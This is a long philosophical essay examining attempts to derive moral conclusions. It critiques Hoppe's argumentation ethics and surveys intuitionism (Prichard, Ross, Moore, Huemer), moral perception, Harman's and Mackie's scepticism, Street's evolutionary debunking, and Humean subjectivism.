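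In 1988 Hoppe relied mainly on line 2, writing that "propositions are not free-floating entities" and that whoever makes one must control some physical means of doing so. The lecture relies more on line 3. Hoppe also holds that a justifiable norm must apply to everyone who can follow an argument, so the right in line 4 extends beyond the two people talking.

Hoppe needs further steps to derive property rights in land and goods. In Mises Daily's *Argumentation and Self-Ownership*, an excerpt from one of his books, he argues that if people had a right to control only their own bodies, everyone would die and nobody would be left to argue. People must therefore be able to acquire other things, either by being the first to use them or by simply declaring ownership. But if declarations were enough, a man could declare that he owned somebody else's body. Latecomers also cannot have the same right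 to a thing as its first user, because the first user would then need permission from all of them, including people not yet born, and would starve while waiting. The lecture adds that people who argue about a conflict show that they want to avoid future conflicts too, which requires every object to have a recognisable owner. Only the first user can take possession without conflict, because nobody else has arrived yet.

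Staying alive requires much less than this. Steele observes that people need to control things to survive, but don't need a *right* to control them, and that a tribe of hunters can live well without anyone owning land or animals outright. The economist David Friedman adds that every society that has lasted a generation has kept some people alive to argue philosophy, and that none was purely libertarian. There are also options besides first use and bare declaration. A village could let whoever clears a field farm it if they give a tenth of the harvest to the poor. Everyone would know who may do what, and there would be no conflict if everyone obeyed. The first-use rule likewise prevents conflict only if people accept it, and those who arrive after all the land has been claimed may not.

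Hoppe denies that he derives an "ought" from an "is". He says his argument shows only which norms people can justify, not that anyone ought to act on them. Douglas Rasmussen asked in the symposium why a person should care about being caught in a performative contradiction. Hoppe replied that people can also ignore the proof that 1 + 1 = 2, and that this is no defect in the proof.

This is a fair answer about motivation. But if Brenda has a right to her body, other people ought not to interfere with it, so the argument contains an "ought" by line 4, where the word "right" first appears. Lines 1 to 3 describe what people do and want when they argue. To get from there to line 4, Hoppe needs the premise that letting someone use their body in a discussion means recognising their right to it.

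### Kidneys, conscripts and barbarians

Murphy and Callahan (2006) largely share Hoppe's politics, but they argue in *Hans-Hermann Hoppe’s Argumentation Ethic* that his argument would prove too little even if that premise were true. Suppose Albert argues that the state may force healthy people to give a kidney to someone who is dying. Brenda needs her brain, and perhaps her ears and mouth, to argue with him, but she doesn't need two kidneys. Albert can therefore grant her everything the discussion requires and still argue that the state may take one of her kidneys.

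Hoppe says this confuses the physiology of arguing with its logic. The question, he says, is which bodies people can justify claiming, not which organs they use when they talk. In his view, by arguing with Brenda, Albert treats her as a separate person with one body of her own, and a kidney is a natural part of that body. *Limited Self-Ownership* (Ashbach, 2021) discusses two other replies that defend the same conclusion. Marian Eabrasu says that Hoppe defines self-ownership as covering the whole body, and Block says that cutting off an opponent's foot during an argument would be an assault on the brain too.

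Ashbach answers that Hoppe cannot rely on a definition here. Hoppe claims that it is *impossible* to argue for any other view without self-contradiction, so he may use only what his opponent has to concede. Albert can concede that Brenda is one person with one body and still think that she has a duty to share part of it. Block's example shows that nobody should maim people during a debate, but Albert did not propose that.

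In Murphy and Callahan's next example, someone argues that people may normally do as they like with their bodies, but that the government may conscript them if the country is invaded. He uses no force during the debate and argues only that force would be justified later.

Hoppe's defenders reply that a proof remains valid after the debate ends. Ashbach quotes the Belgian legal theorist Frank van Dun, who says this of any conclusive argument, and Block, who says it of Pythagoras's theorem. They are right about proofs, but the objection concerns what this proof establishes. As Ashbach explains, the critics argue that it establishes, at most, a right that lasts as long as the debate, not that the proof itself lapses when the debate ends. Similarly, a receipt showing that I hired a bicycle until six o'clock is still good evidence at seven, but it doesn't entitle me to keep the bicycle.

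Hoppe's better reply is that it would be pointless to argue and then ignore the result. He compares this to a judge who plans to find out which of two men is guilty and then punish whichever he likes. Honest arguers must be willing to change their minds and act accordingly, but this applies to both sides and doesn't by itself determine which conclusion the better argument supports. If it favoured conscription, Hoppe would have to accept conscription.

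A rule can be justifiable even if enforcing it stops someone from arguing at that moment. Murphy and Callahan use the example of a cinema to answer the objection that nobody can justify conscription to a soldier who is no longer free to debate it. The cinema requires silence during the film. A man shouts at the screen, and when the staff drag him out, he demands that they first debate whether they have the right to. They tell him to be quiet. Most libertarians would side with the staff, because the man accepted the rule when he bought his ticket.

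The proof may also fail to establish rights for people who are not taking part in the argument. Aristotle thought that barbarians were natural slaves. He could defend this view to other Greeks while respecting their control of their own bodies, and he never had to defend it to a barbarian. He might contradict himself if he did, but Murphy and Callahan point out that people also defend keeping polar bears in zoos without consulting the bears. Block is willing to limit the rights to beings capable of argument. That would include barbarians but leave infants without rights unless another argument covered them.

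Hoppe's requirement that norms apply to everyone does not establish that everyone owns themselves. He allows different rules for different groups if everybody could accept the distinction as "grounded in the nature of things", and Aristotle believed that his distinction was grounded in nature. Aristotle was wrong about barbarians, but to show this we need to know which differences between people matter. Sidgwick's axiom of justice had the same limitation. Murphy and Callahan add that a communist could also propose a universal rule: that everyone has an equal share in everything.

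### Using something and owning it

In all these examples, arguing is assumed to establish some kind of ownership, even if only of a few organs for an hour. Murphy and Callahan's main objection is that arguing establishes no ownership, because people can use a thing without owning it.

Murphy and Callahan imagine a religious woman who believes that God made human bodies and owns them. God allows people to use their bodies, as a landlord allows a tenant to use a flat, but forbids suicide. She can use her own body to argue for this, and expect her opponent to use his, without implying that either of them owns the body they use. In *Defending Argumentation Ethics* (2023), which republishes a 2002 reply to Murphy and Callahan, the libertarian lawyer Stephan Kinsella objects that one can't simply posit that God owns everyone. That would be a reasonable reply to someone trying to convert him, but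 Murphy and Callahan don't hold the woman's view. They need only show that it is consistent, because Hoppe claims that every view denying self-ownership contradicts itself when somebody argues for it.

Their other example is a follower of Henry George, the nineteenth-century American reformer who thought that land should benefit everybody. The follower argues that nobody can debate with him unless he has somewhere to stand, so anyone who denies his right to a piece of land commits a performative contradiction. Hoppe would say that standing on a spot during a debate does not make it yours. In the 2016 lecture, he says that refusing an opponent standing room when people are in conflict over it is not in itself self-contradictory. Murphy and Callahan ask why the same reasoning does not apply to bodies.

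Hoppe would answer that a body is special because each person controls their own body directly and had it before anyone else could take it. This is a good reason to treat bodies differently from land, and probably the one most people would give. But this reason for believing that people own their bodies would be just as good if nobody ever argued. Someone can reject it, as the woman who believes that God owns us does, without misunderstanding what arguing involves.

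The same objection runs through the 1988 symposium. Mitchell Jones asked whether Hoppe could not see the difference between needing control of your vocal apparatus and needing a *right* to control it. He noted that stolen food will keep a person alive and arguing. Steele added that a soldier controls his rifle, but only for as long as his officer allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership*, private property lets people use and manage particular objects as they please, to the exclusion of others, including others who need them more. Nobody needs all of those rights to argue. Rothbard had confused control with ownership in the same way.

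Several contributors objected that slaves have argued with their masters. Hoppe found this almost comical, since he had denied only that slavery could be justified, not that it existed. In his lecture he says that a master who offers to debate slavery with his slave thereby recognises the slave as an independent person, and must let him go. If the master plans to keep him whatever the outcome, Hoppe considers their conversation only "an idle or even cruel parlor game".

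A master who has already made up his mind is not arguing in good faith. But one who keeps his slave during the debate and promises to free him if he loses it is not contradicting himself, even if he is wicked. Courts similarly hear appeals from prisoners without releasing them. Murphy and Callahan point out that libertarians themselves accept that criminals lose some of their rights over their own bodies, although criminals can argue as well as anyone. Hoppe replies that a jailer must be able to show that the prisoner committed a crime. That is a sensible rule about what justifies imprisonment, but it does not follow from the fact that the prisoner is arguing.

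Van Dun complains in *Comment on R.P.Murphy’s & Gene Callahan’s Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe’s Argumentation Ethics* that the two critics did very little to place Hoppe's defence in the context of argumentation. His point has some force against the example of slaves who argue about mathematics, because Hoppe is interested in what people must accept when they try to justify something. But the believer and the follower of George are trying to justify their views, and they have to accept at most that each side may speak.

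### Dominiak's version

Dominiak (2023), in *Argumentation Ethics, Self-Ownership, and Hohfeldian Analysis of Rights*, tries to close the gap by stating exactly which rights Hoppe needs. He uses a classification by the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. Brenda has a *claim* against Albert if he has a duty to her, and she has a *liberty* to do something if she has no duty not to do it. A liberty imposes nothing on anybody else. Two people who see a coin on the pavement are both at liberty to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. Dominiak interprets self-ownership as a claim against everyone that they not interfere with one's body. If Albert denies that Brenda owns herself, the contradiction is then as follows:

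1. Albert's statement implies that Brenda has no claim against interference, and so that he is at liberty to interfere with her body.
2. His act of arguing with her presupposes that he has a duty not to interfere.
3. If he has that duty, she has the claim and he does not have the liberty.
4. So his act presupposes what his statement denies.

Lines 1 and 3 follow from Hohfeld's definitions, so line 2 is the bridge premise. Dominiak supports it by saying that Albert ought not to use force if he wants to settle the disagreement by argument. He sees that this "ought" might be merely practical. Someone who wants to publish in a particular journal, for example, ought to send it a paper but has no duty to do so. Dominiak thinks the "ought" about force is different because the reasons behind it are moral, since force injures people and overrides their autonomy.

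These are good reasons not to attack people, but they don't come from the wish to argue. A kidnapper who wants his captive's honest opinion ought to put his gun away, because a frightened captive will flatter him. That "ought" depends on his wanting the opinion, so it lapses once he has heard enough. He also has a moral duty not to threaten anyone, but he had that duty before he asked. If Albert already accepts the moral duty, Dominiak doesn't need to catch him in a performative contradiction. If Albert doesn't accept it, he can say that he is at liberty to use force and is choosing not to while they talk.

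Friedman had described an ethic of this kind in 1988. On this view, nobody has any rights and everyone may coerce everyone else, but many people defend themselves well enough to control much of their own time. They can argue because others in fact leave them alone. The view is ugly, but someone can argue for it without contradicting himself.

Dominiak acknowledges two further limits. First, even if Albert has a duty concerning Brenda's body, he may not owe it *to her*. If he promises a friend that he will look after her elderly mother, some theorists say that only the friend holds a right, because only she can release him. Dominiak has to assume the rival "interest theory", on which a duty that protects a person's interests gives that person a right. Second, a self-owner has a claim against everyone, while the argument concerns only the person she is talking to. Dominiak compares her right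 to a rope that frays into countless threads, each held by one person who owes her a duty. He says no one can deny in argument that they hold their own thread, but concedes that Albert can still deny that somebody else holds one.

### Why Hoppe's argument convinces some people

Ashbach tries to explain why the dispute has lasted so long, and he begins by making Hoppe's argument as strong as he can. He supposes that Hoppe's opponent is a moral person who would never use anything, including her own body, unless she thought she was entitled to. This excludes cynics who argue because it benefits them. It might then seem that if such a person invites Brenda to reply, she must think Brenda is also entitled to use her own body.

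Ashbach tests this with a private telephone line that only authorised people may use. A security guard on a call hears an intruder pick up another receiver and orders him off the line. The guard relies on the intruder's use of the telephone to deliver the order, but he isn't conceding that the intruder has a right to use it. So people can communicate with someone through something they think that person has no right to use, and sometimes they should.

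He thinks the underlying mistake is that Hoppe and his followers treat property as all or nothing, so that each thing has one owner, who decides everything about it at all times. If that were the only kind of property, conceding that Brenda may use her body for an hour would mean conceding her full ownership of it. Lawyers usually think of property as a bundle of separate rights, which several people can share. The owner of a house may have the right to live in it but not to demolish it, while a neighbour has the right to walk across the garden. Similarly, Brenda could have a right to speak, a right not to be assaulted and a duty to serve on a jury.

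A utilitarian like Sidgwick, for example, can deny self-ownership without contradicting himself. He thinks that everyone ought to use their body for the general happiness, and therefore that nobody has the absolute right over their body that Hoppe describes. If convincing Hoppe would increase happiness, the utilitarian ought to argue with him, so his own theory justifies using his voice.

### Rules for a discussion

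In his third line, Hoppe claims that people who argue are seeking a peaceful agreement. But many people argue to win a competition, impress a friend or earn a fee, and a barrister who argues only for the fee may still give excellent reasons. Hoppe can say that this is not genuine argumentation, but then people who deny self-ownership for purposes other than peaceful agreement do not contradict themselves. Even someone who sincerely wants to know whether conscription is ever right may not be looking for a rule that would prevent every future conflict. What people do while arguing is also a poor guide to what they think is always required. Arguing requires communication, for example, but nobody concludes from this that we have a duty to communicate all the time.

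Even if everyone who argues had to accept self-ownership, it might still be false. Gewirth had the same difficulty moving from what agents must accept to what is true. Friedman's example is the principle that one should never argue about what people should do. Nobody can defend it in argument without breaking it, but that has no bearing on whether it is correct. In the Mises Daily excerpt, Hoppe avoids the problem by defining a valid or true statement as one on which everyone could possibly agree. By this definition, a norm that no arguer can reject is automatically true. But a realist will not accept the definition, and under it "self-ownership is true" means little more than that people who argue cannot consistently deny self-ownership, which Murphy and Callahan's examples put in doubt. If Hoppe means truth in the ordinary sense, Russell's theorem is also an obstacle, because the fact that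 two people are arguing is descriptive and cannot by itself entail that anyone has a substantive duty.

The more modest claims of discourse ethics are easier to defend. If Albert wants to find out by discussion whether he is right, he has good reason to let Brenda speak, answer her objections and not threaten her. If he shouts her down and then says that his view has survived criticism, he is deceiving himself or others. Inviting her to a serious discussion may even give her a claim to fair treatment while it lasts, much as a promise would. These norms are worth having, and people with very different views about property can accept them.

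Some of Hoppe's sympathisers accept that he has not yet proved ownership rights. *Bridging the Use-Ownership Gap* (2023) says that proving a right to property one does not currently possess has been an "enduring problem" for him, and proposes starting instead from the decision to take a dispute to arbitration. This starting point is more promising, since people who choose an arbitrator accept that somebody may settle who owns what. But they can ask the arbitrator to apply almost any law of property, including one that allows taxes and public land. Theodoro (2026), in *Metaethics*, still hopes to prove property rights from a reconstruction of Hoppe's argument without assuming any value judgements.

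A theory of property has to cover things their owners are not using and people those owners have never met. If a stranger camps in a farmer's field while the farmer is asleep, the two are not having a discussion, and the farmer does not need the field to have one. Whether the stranger may stay depends on what gives the farmer a right to the land and how far that right extends.

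## The claim that moral properties are perceived, not deduced

Most people who think it wrong for Albert to rob Brenda have never seen a proof that it is. The Oxford philosopher Harold Prichard thought they didn't need one. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he argued that we know our duties directly, and that asking for a proof of them is a mistake.

### Prichard on asking for a proof

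Prichard observed that people start asking for a proof when their duties become irksome. Someone who has always paid his debts notices what this costs him and asks why he should go on. Prichard thinks philosophers have given only two kinds of answer. One, which he finds in Plato and Mill, is that doing our duty will make us happy. At best this makes us *want* to pay our debts, which doesn't show that we ought to. The other is that paying them is good or brings about something good. But an "ought", Prichard says, "can only be derived from another 'ought'", so this answer needs the premise that what is good ought to exist. He rejects that premise because he thinks "ought" applies only to actions.

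Prichard also thought such answers give the wrong reason. When we ask ourselves why we ought to pay a debt, we answer that we owe the money, not that it will make the creditor more comfortable. In *Underivative Duty*, Hurka (2010) points out that Prichard made the same complaint about Kant, and quotes a recent version of it: even if not everyone could act on a slave-owner's maxim, that is hardly what is wrong with slavery. Gewirth's argument is open to a similar complaint, since burgling Brenda's house is wrong because of what it does to Brenda, not because Albert contradicts himself. Gewirth could fairly reply that a proof can establish a truth without explaining it.

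According to Prichard, we see that we ought to repay a kindness as directly as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may have to think first, but only about the facts. Anna may see no reason to give her neighbour a present until she remembers that he once helped her. After that, she needs no argument to see that she owes him something.

A man who begins to doubt that 7 × 4 = 28 should do the multiplication again, because a general theory of knowledge won't help him. Similarly, if a man doubts that he ought to pay his debts, Prichard advises him to get into a situation where he owes money, or to imagine one vividly. This may help someone who has lost sight of something he once understood. It doesn't help Sidgwick's egoist, who can imagine the debt without seeing a duty to pay it.

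### Ross on principles and verdicts

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) develops a similar view in more detail. He calls a duty that other duties can outweigh, such as the duty to keep a promise, a *prima facie* duty. Ross thinks the principles that state such duties are as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics, though nobody is born knowing them. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, discovers the same about balls on a wire, and eventually sees that two and two must always make four. In the same way, we see that we should keep this promise and that one, and later grasp the general principle. If readers still don't see it, Ross says, he can only ask them to reflect again.

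Ross is much less confident about what anyone ought to do all things considered. He counts a statement as certain only if it is self-evident or follows from self-evident premises, and he says that verdicts about particular acts meet neither condition. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, because no feature of a geometrical figure conflicts with another. But an act can be right in so far as it keeps a promise and wrong in so far as it leaves an injured person in the road. Ross compares the verdict to a judgement about a poem, since no logical rule lets us deduce the merit of the whole from the beauty of some lines and the faults of others.

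Adding up the good consequences doesn't settle what I should do either. Suppose I can do 1,000 units of good for someone by keeping a promise to him, or 1,001 units for someone to whom I have promised nothing. Ross thinks hardly anyone would find it self-evident that I should break the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. So although he compares moral principles to the axioms of geometry, we can't deduce from them what to do in a particular case, as we would deduce a theorem.

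### Moore's open question

If we do know such things directly, there is a further question about what we are seeing. Moore thought that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define, and that it is "non-natural", which roughly means that it is not among the properties the sciences study. He argued for this in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, with what philosophers now call the open-question argument:

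1. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant".
2. Then to ask whether pleasure is good is only to ask whether pleasure is pleasant.
3. But anyone who considers the first question can tell that it is a different one.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".

Moore gives the same argument against defining "good" as "what we desire to desire", and believes it would work against any other definition.

A common objection is that goodness could still be the same thing as pleasantness, just as water is H₂O although "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". Hurka replies on Moore's behalf that "water" means the stuff, whatever its structure, that explains how the liquid in lakes and rivers behaves, so chemists could discover that this stuff is H₂O. Goodness, he argues, has no such hidden structure, and could be identical with pleasantness only if the two words meant the same. But a naturalist, who thinks goodness is a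 natural property, need not accept that it has no hidden structure.

The argument also shows less about the world than Moore wanted. "Ghost" doesn't mean the same as any term in physics, but that doesn't show that ghosts exist.

### McDowell's comparison with colour

In the 1980s the philosophers John McDowell and David Wiggins compared seeing value with seeing colour. We can't explain redness without mentioning how red things look to us. Yet a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, and we can be wrong about its colour in a way that we can't be wrong about whether we are in pain. If values resemble colours, cruelty can be a real feature of an act even though only beings with certain feelings could notice it.

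The comparison with colour has limits. In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram objects that we can change a thing's colour, and so how people respond to it, with a layer of paint, but we can't make a cruel act good by getting people to like it. McDowell can answer this because he never thought the two cases were exactly alike. In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), he says that colours merely elicit a response from us, whereas values *merit* one. A massacre still merits horror even if propaganda stops people from feeling it.

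In *Seeing Color, Seeing Emotion, Seeing Moral Value*, Benjamin De Mesel argues that seeing moral value is more like seeing emotion than seeing color. It makes no sense to tell someone to try to see a white table as black. But if I mistake a woman's tears of joy for grief, you can urge me to look again, and I may then see that she is happy. People get better at seeing emotion with experience, as they do at noticing rudeness or need, and the woman's joy is there whether or not anyone sees it.

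This fits what moral perception is like and how people improve at it. But we can ask the woman how she feels, and nobody can confirm in the same way that an act was wrong. McDowell's word "merit" is normative, so a sceptic who doubts that anything is really wrong will also doubt that anything really merits horror. McDowell isn't trying to derive values from facts about human responses, and his account gives the sceptic no premise to start from.

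### Huemer's appeal to appearances

Huemer's argument about the Repugnant Conclusion relied on intuitions, and he defends using them in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). His principle, which he calls phenomenal conservatism, applies to every kind of belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, the principle is that if it seems to someone that P, then in the absence of defeaters that person has at least some justification for believing P. A defeater is evidence that P is false or that the appearance is unreliable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Measuring the lines gives us a defeater, so we stop believing that they differ in length, though they still look different.

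Huemer defines an intuition as how things seem when we think about them, before we reason from other beliefs. For example, it seems that enjoyment is better than suffering, and that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he didn't commit. He denies that intuitions only repeat what we already believe. Most people think it right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Few of them had a theory that predicted both answers. Even philosophers whose theory implies that the surgeon should kill the patient admit that it seems wrong.

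Huemer doesn't have to explain why understanding a moral proposition should be enough to justify believing it, a difficulty for Ross's account. But his claim is weaker, because the justification may be slight and later evidence can remove it.

Critics ask why we should trust intuition without independent evidence that it is reliable. Huemer replies that we have no such evidence for sight, memory or reasoning either, since we would have to use them to get it. If we had to prove every source of belief reliable before using it, we could never use any. He is right about that, but we can test sight against touch and other people's reports, which could contradict what we see but usually agree with it. We can test moral intuitions only against other moral intuitions.

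Intuitions with unreliable origins are also a problem. To a man brought up to despise a neighbouring people, their suffering may simply seem to matter less. Huemer's principle gives him some justification for believing this, at least until he learns how his upbringing distorted his judgement.

### Libertarian conclusions without an axiom

Huemer reaches political conclusions close to Rothbard's without claiming that anyone who rejects them contradicts themselves. In passages from a draft of *The Problem of Political Authority* quoted by Econlib (2013), he rejects Rand's egoism and denies that rights are absolute. He relies on three premises:

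1. People should not attack, rob, defraud or coerce one another, except in a narrow range of special circumstances.
2. Governments enforce their laws by threatening to use force.
3. A government may not do what it would be wrong for anyone else to do.

It follows that most of what governments do is wrong. Line 1 is ordinary morality and few people deny line 2, so Huemer spends most of the book on line 3. In an essay for Cato Unbound, he imagines that Sam, who works with a charity to help his very poor nephews and nieces, raises money by threatening his neighbours. Nearly everyone would condemn this, and Huemer asks why a government may tax people for the same purpose. If someone answers that most voters approve, or that the results are good, he asks whether a private person's threats would be acceptable if they were popular or useful.

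This is still a deduction, but its premises are moral and Huemer admits that they have exceptions. He can therefore allow that people have substantial duties to help others, which Rothbard's absolute self-ownership ruled out. The weak point is that most people also find it obvious that governments may collect some taxes. Huemer attributes this judgement to bias, but someone who trusts it more than line 3 can use Huemer's own method to reject line 3. In a discussion summarised by Cato Unbound (2013), the libertarian Tom Palmer objects that people in other times and places would not share Huemer's starting intuitions.

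### Harman's burning cat

In *Ethics and observation* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman doubts that moral judgements are observations of anything outside the observer. He imagines that you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see at once that this is wrong, without having to work it out. Harman accepts that this is an observation. It depends on concepts you already have, but so does seeing that the animal is a cat. He asks what explains why you think "That's wrong".

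Harman compares the case of the cat with that of a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton". To explain this thought, we can reasonably suppose that a proton really did go by and cause the trail. If the physicist's training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. In the case of the cat, we need to mention the children, the fire and the moral outlook you grew up with, but he thinks we need not add that the act really was wrong.

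Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts often do help to explain our judgements. We can test this by asking whether we would still have thought the act wrong if it had not been. Any act exactly like this one, in which children torture an animal for fun, would also be wrong, so for this act not to be wrong, something else about it would have to be different. If the children had been pouring water on the cat to put out a fire, for example, we would not have condemned them. So our judgement does depend on whether the act is wrong. Harman might object that this assumes torturing animals for fun is wrong. Sturgeon answers that the physicist also relies on his theory, without which he would have no reason to connect vapour trails with protons.

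The reply works if we may keep our moral beliefs while testing them, as scientists keep most of their theory while testing part of it. A sceptic can still say that the cat's pain and the children's motive explain the judgement, and that wrongness adds nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon thinks wrongness is a natural property, so it can be part of the same explanation. Moore cannot easily give this answer, since it is hard to see how a non-natural property could affect anyone's brain.

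Huemer agrees with Harman that we don't know moral truths by observation, but he denies that this is a problem. We know without any experiment that nothing can be completely red and completely blue at the same time. Harman considered a similar comparison with mathematics, but pointed out that physicists need numbers to explain what they observe, which gives mathematics indirect support, whereas nobody needs moral principles for that purpose. This is a real difference, though people trusted arithmetic long before physics needed it. Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. He noted that we can have evidence for claims about the average American, even though they never explain what we observe about a particular American.

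### Mackie and the strangeness of values

In the same year, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else we know. Someone can learn the height of a mountain without having any interest in climbing it, but recognising an objective value is supposed to give a person a reason to act, regardless of what they want. Mackie found it incredible that such values could exist, and thought we would need an equally strange faculty to detect them.

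McDowell answers that values do not have to move everybody. They give reasons to people who can recognise them, and somebody blind to cruelty may watch it unmoved, as a colour-blind person may miss the red berries on a bush. López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, thinks this kind of answer faces a dilemma. If "valuable" refers to the responses of people as they actually are, values stay the same even if people's responses change. But people who had developed differently might not care about those values, so the link with motivation that Mackie found strange is not necessary. If "valuable" refers to whatever responses people happen to have, the link is necessary, but values change with the people. McDowell takes the first option and says the link was only meant to hold for those who can recognise value. This makes values less mysterious, but it doesn't explain how a fact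 can call for a response.

The best realist answer is that we already believe in facts of this sort. If all the evidence shows that a bridge is about to collapse, Albert ought to believe it, however much he would rather not. In his introduction to *Methods in Ethics* (2015), Ben Colburn describes an 1891 discussion in which J. H. Muirhead and G. F. Stout argued that reducing ethics to scientific belief cannot make it more respectable, because what we ought to believe is a normative matter too. Mackie presumably thought that his arguments gave readers a reason to agree with him, and that would also be a fact of this sort.

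A sceptic can say that we have reasons to believe things only because we want the truth, or want what true beliefs help us get. The American philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a good counterexample. Someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends, and has no use for the information, overhears the ending. She still has a conclusive reason to believe it. If Kelly is right, some reasons don't depend on what anyone wants, and Mackie's objection would wrongly rule them out. This doesn't show that moral reasons are among them. A sceptic could also reject both moral reasons and reasons for belief. He could not then claim that we ought to believe him, but his view might still be true.

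### Disagreement

Mackie's other main argument was that moral codes vary between societies. He thought the best explanation was that people come to approve of the way they already live. They approve of monogamy, for instance, because they live in a society where marriage is monogamous.

Prichard anticipated this objection in a footnote, replying that only a morally developed person can appreciate an obligation, and that people who miss one have usually not thought carefully enough about the facts. Many moral disputes do result from disagreement about facts. People who burned witches, for example, believed that witches existed and did terrible harm. But Huemer and his critics agree about all the numbers in the Repugnant Conclusion and still disagree about which world is better. McDowell adds that someone who is right may not be able to persuade everyone, and that a person may fail to see that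 an argument is good without being at fault. Both points are true in any subject, but they don't show which side in a moral dispute has failed to see something.

Mathematicians also disagree about some axioms without concluding that mathematics has no truths. But they agree on what counts as a proof, so they can settle what follows from each axiom. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane examines whether ideas from the philosophy of mathematics could help solve problems in ethics, and Colburn describes his verdict as pessimistic.

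It seems more reasonable to adjust our confidence to the amount of disagreement, as Sidgwick's fourth test does. Huemer accepts that an intuition many people reject is more likely to be mistaken than one nearly everyone shares. We can then be very sure that the children should not burn the cat, and much less sure who owns unused land.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Even agreement may not be good evidence if everyone's intuitions share an unreliable source. The American philosopher Sharon Street, who thinks values depend on our attitudes, argued in 2006 that natural selection could be such a source. People nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours, and ancestors who thought so probably left more descendants. Darwin remarked that if humans had been reared like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their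 brothers.

A realist believes that moral truths are independent of all this, and so faces a dilemma. If those truths have no connection to the beliefs that selection favoured, our beliefs could be mostly true only by an extraordinary coincidence. If selection favoured these beliefs *because* they were true, that is a biological hypothesis, and Street thinks it is a poor one. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not they ought to care for them, so the explanation doesn't need the belief to be true. Beliefs about our surroundings are different, because their truth helps explain why they aid survival. If two wolves go into a cave and one comes out, someone who thinks the cave is empty may be eaten because a wolf is still inside.

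David Enoch, who invented the shmagent, offered a reply in 2010:

1. Survival is, at least usually, good.
2. Selection favours creatures whose judgements about value lead them to do what helps them survive.
3. So selection tends to give creatures judgements that are roughly in line with what is good.

This explains the match without appealing to coincidence or saying that goodness caused anyone's beliefs. Its obvious weakness is that line 1 is one of the judgements in question. Enoch's defenders reply, much as Huemer would, that we can't check our eyesight without relying on our senses either. But one of Darwin's intelligent bees could argue that the strength of the hive is good, that selection favours bees who promote it, and that bees are therefore reliable judges of whether to kill their brothers. A realist can consistently say that the bees would be wrong and we are right, but this won't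 reassure anyone who has begun to doubt that our moral judgements are reliable.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution does not explain every moral belief equally well. Selection should make us favour our relatives and friends, so it is hard to see why it would lead us to Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence, that a stranger's good matters as much as our own. They conclude that we reached the axiom by reasoning and can trust it more. Street could answer that the axiom merely extends a sympathy that evolved for use within small groups. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, the realist has to rely on this strong axiom, which many people reject, and put less trust in duties that nearly everyone accepts, such as gratitude.

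## Why subjectivists think every derivation begins from a preference

Subjectivists have a general explanation of why so many moral derivations fail. In their view, each author starts from something he or she happens to value and presents it as something nobody can reasonably reject. The argument behind this charge is roughly as follows:

1. A moral conclusion that applies to someone gives that person a reason to act.
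2. People have a reason to do something only if it serves something they care about.
3. Neither logic nor the facts require anyone to care about anything in particular.
4. So a moral derivation either starts from a value that its hearer may lack, or ends in a conclusion that its hearer may have no reason to act on.

Rothbard's case against joint ownership of people starts from the assumption that human survival is valuable, so it won't persuade anyone who doesn't mind if the human race dies out. If "right" has its weaker meaning in Gewirth's argument, Albert can ignore the conclusion. He can agree that Brenda's purposes require him to leave her savings alone, and still take them.

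Hume's Law requires only that an argument for a moral conclusion have an "ought" among its premises. Subjectivists add that no "ought" gives a person a reason unless it connects with something that person cares about.

### Hume on reason and desire

Line 3 comes from Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, he divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither can move anyone by itself. One kind deals with abstract relations, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay what he owes. The other kind traces causes and effects, and learning that a cause and an effect are connected won't change what we do if we care about neither.

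Hume also denies that a desire can be false. A belief is false if it misrepresents something, but he thinks a passion represents nothing. When I am angry, my anger is no more a copy of something else than my height is. We can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if we choose means that won't achieve our end, and in both cases the mistake is in the belief. So Hume thinks it is not unreasonable to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to ruin myself to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, or to prefer my own lesser good to my greater. His argument therefore counts against Sidgwick's axiom of prudence as much as against his axiom of benevolence.

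Hume's comparison of anger to height is not convincing, because people are usually angry at somebody for something, and it makes sense to ask whether the person deserves it. Hume could answer that what people deserve depends on a further feeling, but that doesn't follow from what anger is like. And even if reasoning alone never moves anyone, this is a point about what causes actions. It doesn't yet show that a man who cares only about his finger has no reason to save the world.

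### Westermarck on the origin of moral judgements

The Finnish anthropologist and philosopher Edward Westermarck (1862–1939) explained moral judgements by the emotions that produce them. As the American philosopher Brand Blanshard explains the theory in *Subjectivism*, we feel kindly towards people who cause pleasure and hostile towards people who cause pain. We then treat our tendency to feel this way about some kind of conduct as a quality of the conduct itself, much as someone who is worried about rain calls the clouds threatening. On this view, the quality seems real because people who grew up with the same customs mostly agree about it, and because parents, teachers and churches present moral rules as facts.

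Westermarck admitted that people who call an act wrong mean that it is objectively wrong, but he thought such judgements, in that sense, are always false. A clear-headed person can truthfully say only that the act tends to arouse disapproval in him. On his view, ethics can describe what people feel but can't establish what they should do.

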